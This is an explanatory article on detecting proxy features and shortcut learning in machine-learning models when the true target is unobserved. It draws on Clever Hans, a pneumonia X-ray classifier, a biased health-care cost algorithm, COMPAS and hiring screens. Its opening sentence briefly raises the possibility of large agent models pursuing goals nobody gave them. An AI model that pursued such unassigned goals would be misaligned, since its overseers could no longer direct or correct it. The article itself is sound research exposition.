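# Detecting the proxies a model relies on when its true target cannot be observed

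## Targets, labels and proxy features

In machine learning, the target is what a model's designers want it to predict. A proxy feature is a property of the input that correlates with the target and that the model uses in its place. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may identify sick patients by the make of the scanner. Such a model can score very well because scanner and sickness are correlated in both the training data and the test data. Researchers have developed several families of methods for detecting what a model relies on, first for models that screen patients, job applicants and loan requests, and more recently for large models that act as agents and might pursue a goal nobody gave them. Detection is hardest when nobody has recorded the target.

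### Learning from labelled examples

Most screening programs learn from labelled examples. Designers collect many inputs, such as X-rays, and give each one a label, such as 1 if the radiologist's report mentions pneumonia and 0 if it does not. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an image into a probability *p* that the label is 1. A loss function measures how far *p* is from the label. The usual loss is −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so it is large for a confident wrong answer and almost zero for a confident right one. After each batch of images, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

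The loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so any image feature that brings the two closer lowers it, whether or not that feature is in the lungs. If pneumonia cases tend to come with a certain mark in the corner of the image, training strengthens the model's response to the mark as well as to cloudy patches in the lung. The model may well come to rely more on the mark, since it is easier to detect.

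Designers keep some of the data out of training and use it as a test set, which exposes a model that has merely memorised its examples. A model that depends on the mark in the corner can still do well on the test set, because the test images usually come from the same hospitals and carry the same marks.

### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Hans, a stallion that tapped out answers with his right forefoot. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing him to visitors in Berlin in 1904. Hans added fractions, read the time from a watch and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Fraud was hard to believe because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. One of them, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a closer investigation and put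 his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst (1911) reported the results almost trial by trial in *Clever Hans*.

Pfungst first tested whether the horse Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was shown cards with numbers on them, held so that nobody present could read them, and he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. In 42 trials scattered among these, the questioner knew the number, and Hans was right 98% of the time. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or strange surroundings could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, neither hearing the other's. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

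Hans evidently needed to see someone who knew the answer. With large blinders on, he answered 6% of questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. A calendar test showed how strict the controls had to be. Nobody present was supposed to know the answers, but Hans got 4 dates out of 14 right, and it turned out that his keeper was standing by and happened to know those four.

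Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and when Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly. He didn't know he was doing it. Pfungst then made the movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result. Bending forward was enough to start Hans tapping, even without a question.

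In an ordinary exhibition, the correct number and the head-jerk always occurred together, so every success fitted both explanations equally well, and more successes would not have shown which was right. Pfungst's experiments succeeded where months of exhibitions had failed because he changed one thing, so that the two no longer coincided, and watched the answers.

He also suggested how the horse had learned this without anyone intending it. Von Osten taught with wooden pins, balls on a counting frame and spoken number words, and gave Hans a carrot or some bread when the tapping stopped at the right count. The pins, balls and words varied from lesson to lesson, while von Osten's straightening up at the last tap was the "one constant element". The food acted like a loss function in machine learning. It strengthened whatever came before a correct answer, and the head-jerk came before a correct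 answer more reliably than arithmetic did.

### The pneumonia classifier

The best-known modern counterpart is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The Mount Sinai images, many of them from patients too ill to leave the ward, were labeled "pneumonia" in 34.2% of cases, compared with only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

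They trained an image classifier on combined data from NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

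The classifier's score of 0.931 is less impressive than it looks, because Zech and colleagues scored 0.861 with a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH, and a ranking by hospital alone scores the average of those two shares. Within a single hospital, where the rule cannot tell patients apart, the classifier scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

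One can also calculate from the published counts how strongly training would favour the hospital as a feature. A model that predicts the overall rate of about 10% for every image in the pool has an average loss of 0.33. A model that predicts 34% for Mount Sinai images and 1% for NIH images has an average loss of 0.22, so using the hospital alone cuts the loss by a third.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images, so the information was clearly available to use. The small metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right identified the hospital, but most regions of the image were also enough by themselves.

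To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training pools. Each pool held 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899, and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection held just 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise at the two hospitals is large and telling on its own, since their X-rays had not become easier to read.

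### The vocabulary

The *target* is what the designers want the model to predict or bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Von Osten wanted a horse that could do sums, and Zech and colleagues wanted to know which patients had pneumonia. The *label* is the recorded quantity that stands in for the target during training. For von Osten it was the count at which he handed over the carrot, and for Zech and colleagues it was the wording of a radiologist's report.

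A label may not match the target it stands for. At Mount Sinai, software assigned the labels and marked an image positive if the radiologist had even mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Doctors cannot diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, because they also need to know the patient's symptoms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the labelling software still labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists checked a sample of public labels for the paper and disagreed with a substantial number. Some of these errors are random noise, while a consistent difference between label and target in one direction is called label bias.

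The *proxy feature* was the head-jerk in one case and the look of a hospital's images in the other. *Reliance* means causal dependence, so that changing the feature alone changes the output. Pfungst proved reliance in this sense, and Zech and colleagues came close. They changed the mix of training data and saw the scores move as expected if the model relied on the feature. But they did not edit an individual Mount Sinai X-ray to look like an NIH one and check whether its pneumonia score fell.

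A *screening model* decides who or what goes on to the next stage. Examples include a résumé filter and a triage tool that chooses which X-rays a doctor reads first. Zech and colleagues simulated screening by setting their pooled classifier's cut-off to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. It then flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 77% of those from Indiana.

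### Correlated, used, wrong

People often conflate three questions about proxies: whether a feature correlates with the label, whether the model uses it, and whether using it is wrong.

Correlation is a property of the data, and one can establish it without a model. The hospital correlated with the pneumonia label because one hospital's pneumonia rate was almost thirty times the other's. The near-perfect hospital detector shows that a network *could* read the hospital from the image. Rafferty and Rajan trained a similar detector on four public X-ray collections from the United States and Spain, again with near-perfect accuracy, so this is still possible. Neither detector shows whether a given diagnostic model uses this information.

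Whether a model uses a proxy is a fact about the model, but people often infer it from a drop in score at a new hospital, which is weak evidence. Rafferty and Rajan moved a DenseNet, a common type of network, from NIH images to images from Stanford, and its AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.516, barely better than chance. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did the same with a smaller DenseNet, and its AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The two teams used different sets of diseases, and they scored the Stanford images against different labels, one set extracted by software and the other agreed by several radiologists. On images from Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label, the AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' network rose from 0.829 to 0.893. A change in score depends on the model, the patients and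 the quality of the labels, so it is hard to say how much of it, if any, comes from a proxy.

Controlled changes to the training data are a better way to detect proxies. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained a model on tumour slides from many medical centres, leaving out one centre. They then trained it again with that centre's slides for every cancer type except one, and tested both versions on the missing type. The second version had seen more of the centre, so it should have done at least as well. If it makes more mistakes, and the increase is larger than for the types it did see, it is probably treating the centre's staining or scanning as a sign of the other cancers. They found that the model relied substantially on such centre-specific features.

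Whether it is wrong for a model to use a proxy depends on what the model is for, not on how accurate it is or how much it relies on the proxy. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so the two often appear together in X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses NIH test images in which 1,692 of the 2,665 images labelled with a collapsed lung also show a drain. A model that looks for the drain could do well at any hospital but, as Zech and colleagues point out, would be useless in an emergency department, because patients arriving there have not yet had a drain put in. A similar problem arises when a model uses signs of a portable scanner to predict pneumonia. Sicker patients are scanned in bed, so the association is real, but the doctor at the bedside already knows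 about it.

There are also features that predict well but that a decision-maker has no right to use. For example, a lender's model might forecast defaults accurately from an applicant's neighbourhood, which might be standing in for race. A proxy is called a shortcut if it fails or is illegitimate where the model is used. Many proxies have neither problem, such as the cough a doctor listens for.

Pfungst could compare the number on the card with the taps. Zech and colleagues had labels from a third hospital that were good enough to score against. Many designers have no such way to check a model against its true target. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but its records show only whom earlier managers hired and how they rated them, not how the rejected applicants would have done. A health system may want to find the patients in greatest need, but its records show who received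 care. If a model relies on a feature that predicts the record but not the need, its answers will still score as correct on the test set, and on the next hospital's test set if that hospital keeps the same kind of records.

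## What changes when the true target cannot be observed

The employer and the health system have a label for everyone in their training data, but they cannot observe the target for any of them. Statisticians write X for a model's inputs, Y for the target and Y* for the label, although some papers put the star on the target instead. A model learns to estimate the average Y* among people with inputs X, and its users hope this is close to the average Y for the same people.

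### Three ways to lose sight of the target

With *label bias*, the data include a label for everyone, but the label measures something other than the target. For example, courts want to know which defendants will commit another crime, but developers train risk scores on arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to sell or use drugs, although police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug offences. A model that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that difference in arrests.

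With *selective labels*, outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Such labels can mislead even when they are all correct. Suppose loan officers approved people without steady work only when something in the interview reassured them. Those borrowers mostly repay, so a model trained on the bank's records learns that unsteady work doesn't raise the risk of default.

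Sometimes the target is a *construct*, an idea such as creditworthiness or employee quality that nobody can measure directly. A good enough witness could confirm whether an unreported burglary happened, but people have to agree on what makes a good employee before anyone can judge how good one is. A measurement's *construct validity* is how well it captures the idea it stands for. Performance reviews have doubtful construct validity because managers often rate some groups too harshly. Reward models, whose scores stand in for human judgement when developers train other models, also raise the question of how well those scores capture that judgement.

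These problems often occur together. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness, and by their count 69% had a biased label and 85% had a selection problem.

### The causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagrams below, G is the group a person belongs to, D is an earlier decision about that person, and Z is whatever the decision-maker knew that is not in the model's inputs.

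| Problem | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Y → Y* ← G | Illness raises medical spending, and so does easy access to doctors |
| Selective labels | X → D ← Z → Y, and Y* exists only if D = 1 | A loan officer approves an applicant after a reassuring interview |
| Construct | Y → Y*₁ and Y → Y*₂, with no record of Y itself | Reviews and sales figures both partly reflect an employee's quality |

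*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines these in a single diagram and adds arrows from the decision to both the target and the label. For example, enrolling a patient in a care programme can improve their health (the target) while raising their medical costs (the label). Anyone who treats higher costs as a sign of illness will then conclude that the programme made the patient worse.

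The arrow from the group G to the label Y* makes the label biased. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) accordingly defines a label caused by the target Y as unbiased if, among people with the same Y, it does not depend on the group (Y* ⊥ G | Y). Checking this directly requires data on Y.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in each group need extra care. People in group B find it harder to see a doctor. The records show high spending for 45 of the 50 people who need extra care in group A, for 25 of the 50 in group B, and for nobody else.

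| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| In need | 50 | 50 |
| High spending on record | 45 | 25 |
| In need, with low spending on record | 5 | 25 |

A model that perfectly predicts spending matches all 200 labels and scores 100%, but it misses 5 people who need care in group A and 25 in group B, half of those in B who need it. A model that perfectly predicts need flags those 30 people, but each one counts as a mistake on the test, so it scores 170 out of 200, or 85%. A developer who chooses by test accuracy will choose the spending model, even though it is worse at finding people who need care.

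More careful work on the same records would not help. Another population could have identical inputs and spending, but with the 70 high spenders as the only people who need care. There, group B really is healthier, and the model that predicts spending makes no mistakes. Any calculation that uses only X and Y* must give the same result for both populations, so it cannot show which one is real.

This also applies to studies of the model's features. An analyst can establish reliance on a feature, for example by changing a postcode and seeing the prediction fall, but needs information about Y to tell whether the lower prediction is closer to the person's need. The same is true of newer tools. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for health data based on a learning curve, which plots how a model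 improves as it trains on more examples. With spending as the only label, each group's curve would be the same in both populations, so an analyst would need another label or outside knowledge to tell the populations apart.

### The health-care cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial algorithm. The researchers had its inputs, scores and label, along with medical records from which they could measure health separately. Outsiders rarely get such access. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients who scored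 above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Judged by its label, cost, the algorithm treated the two groups similarly. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later incurred average costs of $35,541, compared with $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to understate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and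 colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three models of their own in the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was moderately worse at predicting costs. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

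Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected the scores only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% in one that picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then helped the researchers build a label that combined cost with health. The new label cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

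The number of chronic conditions is itself a label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. If that was true of the Black patients here, the real gap in health was wider than the published one. The laboratory results depend less on a doctor's opinion, although someone still has to order the test.

### Strokes and people who go to the doctor

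Cost and health have different names, which gives a careful developer some warning. Developers have no such warning with the stroke model in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017), which used emergency patients' records to predict who would soon have a stroke. An earlier stroke and a history of heart disease were among the strongest predictors, as any doctor would expect, but so were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening, and sinusitis.

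Sinusitis and cancer screening do not cause strokes, but like strokes, they are recorded only when a patient sees a doctor. A person who has a mild stroke and stays at home, or whose doctor sends them home without a scan, appears in the data as someone who didn't have a stroke. The tendency to seek care therefore makes both a sinusitis record and a stroke record more likely, so the two records are correlated even if the illnesses are unrelated. Sinusitis is a proxy feature here for being the kind of patient who gets a diagnosis.

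Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that in health data both the inputs and the label contain measurement errors, and a model can reproduce and even magnify the mistakes behind them. Their list of stroke predictors is suggestive rather than conclusive, because they had no independent count of strokes. The list was useful only because someone with medical knowledge found it odd.

### How a predictive feature can do harm

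Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that even a useful input can make a model worse when the label is biased. Developers often give a model every input they have because they assume that useless ones do no harm.

Suppose two defendants have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that defendant probably committed fewer offences to get the same record. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he is less likely to offend again. But police are more likely to arrest him again. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better, but it will wrongly rank him as more likely to offend.

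For the general result, let Z be the extra feature, and compare the prediction E[Y* | X, Z], which uses it, with E[Y* | X], which does not. Each is the best possible prediction of the label from its inputs. The theorem concerns their mean squared error on the target:

If Cov(E[Y* | X, Z], Y | X) ≤ 0, then leaving Z out does at least as well.

A simpler condition applies when the prediction is linear in Z. Leaving Z out does at least as well as including it if, among people with the same X, Z's correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs.

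The proof also gives an exact rule. Adding Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X without changing their average. This changes the squared error on the target by

E[Var(E[Y* | X, Z] | X)] − 2 E[Cov(E[Y* | X, Z], Y | X)].

The feature does harm whenever this is positive, which can happen even if Z correlates with the label and the target in the same direction. Suppose that, with X held fixed, living in a certain area raises the chance of arrest by 10 percentage points and the chance of offending by 2. A model that uses the area overstates the difference in offending by 8 points, while a model that ignores it understates the difference by 2.

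Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra features do no harm on average if the label is the target plus random error unrelated to the inputs, so the usual advice to include them still holds in that case.

A developer can calculate how Z relates to the label but must assume how it relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from an American county. They had no data on actual reoffending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

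They could run a firmer test on health data, using a synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs. Another predicted them from only the 128 inputs that described current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because they removed all 22 inputs together, the test does not show which ones made the larger model worse, though past spending is an obvious candidate.

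### What outside information can add

The most direct remedy is to measure the target properly for a few people. In the worked example, 55 people in group A and 75 in group B have low recorded spending. If a nurse examined a random 30 of these people from each group, she would expect about 3 in need in group A and 10 in group B, which is enough to suggest something is wrong. This assumes that the people who agree to an examination resemble those who refuse, and that the nurse judges both groups equally well. For hiring models, researchers can also write pairs of résumés in which one candidate is deliberately made better.

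A second label for everyone is easier to get, and Obermeyer and colleagues used one when they compared the chronic conditions of patients with the same score. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the target causes the second label and that label is unbiased, a difference between groups at the same score means that the groups also differ on the target. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because noise in the second label can hide a real difference. Someone also has to know which label to trust. Spending and diagnoses led to different conclusions about the Black patients' health, and the reason for preferring diagnoses came from decades of research on access to care. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that a common fix, fitting a separate model to each group, makes predictions of a biased label more accurate but can make the treatment of the groups less fair.

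Researchers address selective labels by looking for cases where something close to chance decided who received a label. In emergency care, a heart attack test has a result only if a doctor ordered it. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used the fact that some emergency shifts test more patients than others. If patients do not choose their shift, patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts should be similar, and the extra tests give information about people whom other doctors would have sent home. The comparison supported the paper's finding that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

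Comparing shifts with different testing rates assumes that the shifts differ only in how much they test. If the high-testing shifts also had more nurses, for instance, patients might do better for that reason. The comparison also provides no information about patients whom no shift would test, and it doesn't correct bias in the labels of patients who have them.

An institution can also deliberately introduce chance into its decisions. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) considers a university that gives every applicant some chance of admission. A student who had a one-in-ten chance of getting in can then count as ten students in training, to make up for nine similar applicants whose grades are never observed. Such large weights make the results erratic, so Rateike and colleagues also train on the application data of rejected students. Grades may still be a biased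 label for potential. To deal with this, they assume that potential has the same distribution in every social group, which many people would accept as a principle but which admissions data cannot test.

Another approach is to model how the label is produced. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) does this for diabetes, using a survey that asked people whether they had been diagnosed. The model gives each person an unknown severity. Anyone whose severity passes a threshold has diabetes, but the threshold for being diagnosed is higher, and higher still for people without health insurance. The gaps' approximate sizes come from public health research on how common diabetes is. The resulting predictions were more accurate and fairer than those of an ordinary model trained on diagnoses.

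The survey alone could not have supplied the gaps, and if the outside figures are wrong, the corrected predictions will be wrong too. The method has limits even when the figures are right. In the worked example, the health system could use a reliable estimate that half of each group needs care to work out that it is missing 25 people in group B, but not to identify which of the 75 low spenders they are.

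When nobody knows how biased the label is, it may still be possible to calculate how much the bias could matter. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had reported in 2016 that it gave more false alarms for Black defendants and missed more white defendants who went on to reoffend. Let *r* be the share of white defendants whom police arrested again, *m* the share whom police arrested again after a low-risk score, and *α* the share who reoffended without an arrest. Among all white defendants who reoffended, the proportion with a low-risk score must then lie between

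*m* / (*r* + *α*) and (*m* + *α*) / (*r* + *α*).

The lower figure applies if all the hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores, and the upper figure if they all had low-risk ones. To simplify the algebra, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended. Setting *α* to 0.12 makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal, yet in most of the scenarios this value allows, the gaps in error rates were wider than ProPublica had reported. This counts against the argument, made by some defenders of COMPAS, that the unequal error rates simply followed from unequal rates of reoffending.

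Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose an auditor in the worked example knows only that up to 30 needy people in either group might have low spending on record. The spending model could then be missing between 0% and 40% of the needy people in group A, and between 0% and 55% of those in group B. These ranges contain the true figures of 10% and 50%, but they are also consistent with group A being worse off.

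Fawkes and colleagues automated such calculations for any mixture of label bias and selection. On the 14 datasets, realistic amounts of bias often made the bounds too wide to be informative. Measures of how often a positive prediction is correct in each group were the most fragile. Comparisons of the rates at which a model selects people from each group were the least fragile, but they don't use the outcome, so they cannot show whether the model selected the right people.

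## When a proxy is a shortcut, and how candidates are found

Most of these checks begin with a suspicion, for example that people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. An auditor who has only a model and its data must first decide which features to suspect. Doing so requires a definition of a bad feature and a way to find candidates that nobody has thought of yet.

### Three definitions of a spurious feature

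Under the *transfer* definition, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the target does not hold elsewhere. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes shortcuts this way, as rules that do well on standard tests and fail under harder conditions. Under the *causal* definition, a feature is spurious if it has no causal link to the target. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) defines confounding features this way. Under the *legitimacy* definition, a feature is spurious if the decision-maker has no right to use it, however well it predicts. One example is proxy discrimination, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes as discrimination by a model that relies on stand-ins for demographic information.

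The definitions often disagree:

| Feature | Does the correlation fail elsewhere? | Does it lack a causal link to the target? | Is it illegitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag on an X-ray | Yes, at a new hospital | Yes | Yes, if the doctor wants a reading of the lungs |
| Snow behind a wolf | Yes, in a zoo | Debatable | No |
| Gap in a résumé | Often not | Unknown | Often |
| Chest pain in a patient's notes | Only where access to care differs | No | Usually not |

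The hospital tag comes closest to failing every test, but the transfer definition rules it out only if the model is used outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained would keep its high score as long as it was used only at those two hospitals and their pneumonia rates stayed far apart.

Delzer and Bender also mention a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. If effects of the target count as causally linked to it, the snow may count, because an animal's species affects where it lives and therefore what is behind it in photographs. Fever is likewise an effect of infection, and nobody calls it a spurious sign of infection. Anyone who wants to reject the snow but accept fever has to say which causal paths are acceptable.

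The definitions conflict over résumé gaps. If managers everywhere mark applicants down for time out of work, a gap predicts their decisions at every firm and passes the transfer test. Yet many gaps come from illness or raising children, so an employer who penalises them may be screening out disabled people and mothers. It is unclear whether a gap has any causal link to doing the job well. Skills may fade after two years away, but a firm with selective labels can't tell from its records whether they do. Screening can also strengthen the correlation between gaps and rejection. Bommasani and colleagues note that longer unemployment can reduce a person's chance of later interviews, so a rejection because of a gap can make the gap longer and the next rejection more likely.

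Chest pain is harder still, because it is partly a good feature and partly a bad one. Heart disease causes chest pain, but a note of chest pain, like sinusitis in the stroke model, is also a sign that the patient sees doctors. A model trained on diagnoses gives the note some weight for each reason, and nothing in the records separates the two.

The causal definition is the hardest to apply when the target is missing, because data on the label alone can't establish a link to the target. Common knowledge is enough to judge the hospital tag, but nobody has comparable knowledge about résumé gaps. The transfer definition needs only data from a second place, but a feature that predicts only the label will pass if that place keeps the same kind of records.

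The legitimacy definition requires a rule about what is acceptable, and an auditor can often apply the rule without measuring the target at all.

### Four million job applications

American employment regulators use such a rule, the four-fifths rule. They may investigate an employer if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

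Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to 4,197,168 applications from 2018 to 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics had screened all of them using online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The target was presumably job performance, but the label was only whether a record came from a current employee. Employers typically rejected applicants whom the classifier did not recommend.

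Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled figures pass the rule. Under the law, however, each job is assessed separately. When Bommasani and colleagues assessed them this way, 10.62% of the positions they could test failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.32% for Asian applicants. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed the rule for them.

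Pooling hides such differences because a high rate in one job can cancel a low rate in another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and so could recommend both sexes equally often overall. Grouping the positions by occupation also hid nearly all of the disparities. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Some positions will fail by luck when researchers test hundreds, but the published figures already correct for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants. The figures cover only the minority of applicants who stated their race.

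The study doesn't identify which features caused the disparities. The games contain no names or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so the responsible features are probably not obvious. The current employees in some roles may have been mostly of one race. Any habit of play more common among them than among the random profiles would then help the classifier, whether or not it helped anyone do the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not test whether the models picked better workers.

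### Finding candidates that nobody has named

An employer that fails the four-fifths test still has to find the feature responsible. Researchers have several ways to find candidate features without starting from a list.

One way to find candidate proxies is to group the model's errors and look for what they have in common. If a classifier mistakes huskies in snow for wolves and wolves on grass for dogs, the background is an obvious candidate. A method called Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender summarise, uses errors without requiring anyone to interpret them. It trains a weak model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as members of under-represented groups, and gives them extra weight when training a second model.

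ShortcutProbe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, looks for the common element inside the model. Suppose a classifier labels a set of birds as waterbirds, and some of them are really land birds. The method represents each image by the numbers that reach the model's last layer, and searches for a small set of directions in those numbers that are enough on their own to produce the answer "waterbird" for both kinds of bird. A water background might supply such a direction. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

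λ × (loss on the full images) / (loss using only those directions),

where λ is a constant. The ratio falls when the model gets the full images right and when the suspect directions alone no longer lead to the right answer. Nobody has to name the water, but someone has to label the birds.

Another approach is to look for features that a model learns early, because neural networks tend to rely on simple features over complicated ones. Delzer and Bender illustrated this by training a model to judge the brightness of a small square when the background brightness matched the right answer in 98% of images. Its average accuracy across the four combinations of square and background was 51.1%, close to guessing, because it used the background almost exclusively. They trained another model to recognise blond hair when the person's sex matched the answer, also in 98% of images. Sex is harder to read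 from a face than brightness is from a background, and this model scored 72.7%. An analyst can therefore stop training early and examine the inputs that the model already classifies confidently. Features found this way are only possible shortcuts, since a good feature can also be simple.

A third approach compares environments, such as hospitals or years, and treats features whose relationship with the label changes between them as candidates. Invariant risk minimization, for example, trains a model to use only features whose relationship with the label is stable. Finally, a language model can read examples and propose patterns, much as a doctor might read a list of stroke predictors and question why sinusitis is on it.

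Error-based methods fail when the label is biased. In the earlier example of 200 people, the model that perfectly predicted spending missed 30 people who needed care but made no errors according to its label. There would be no errors to group, and ShortcutProbe would have no misclassified examples to use. The model that perfectly predicted need would appear to make 30 errors, 25 of them in group B, so an analyst would conclude that the better model had a problem with group B. Just Train Twice would give those 30 people extra weight with the label "low spending", which would train the second model to turn them away.

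Comparing environments also requires labels, but it can work even if they are somewhat biased. If one hospital offers free transport and another doesn't, the relationship between living far away and having a diagnosis will differ between them, and comparing them may reveal the bias. The comparison won't reveal a bias common to every environment, which could easily occur in hiring. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. That suggests the models gave weight to similar features at many employers, so comparing employers might not reveal a bad feature.

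An analyst can list candidate proxies without trusted labels, either by looking at what the model learns early in training or by asking a language model to propose some. The analyst then has to use outside knowledge to decide which candidates stand in for the target and which are signs of it.

### A test of detection and repair

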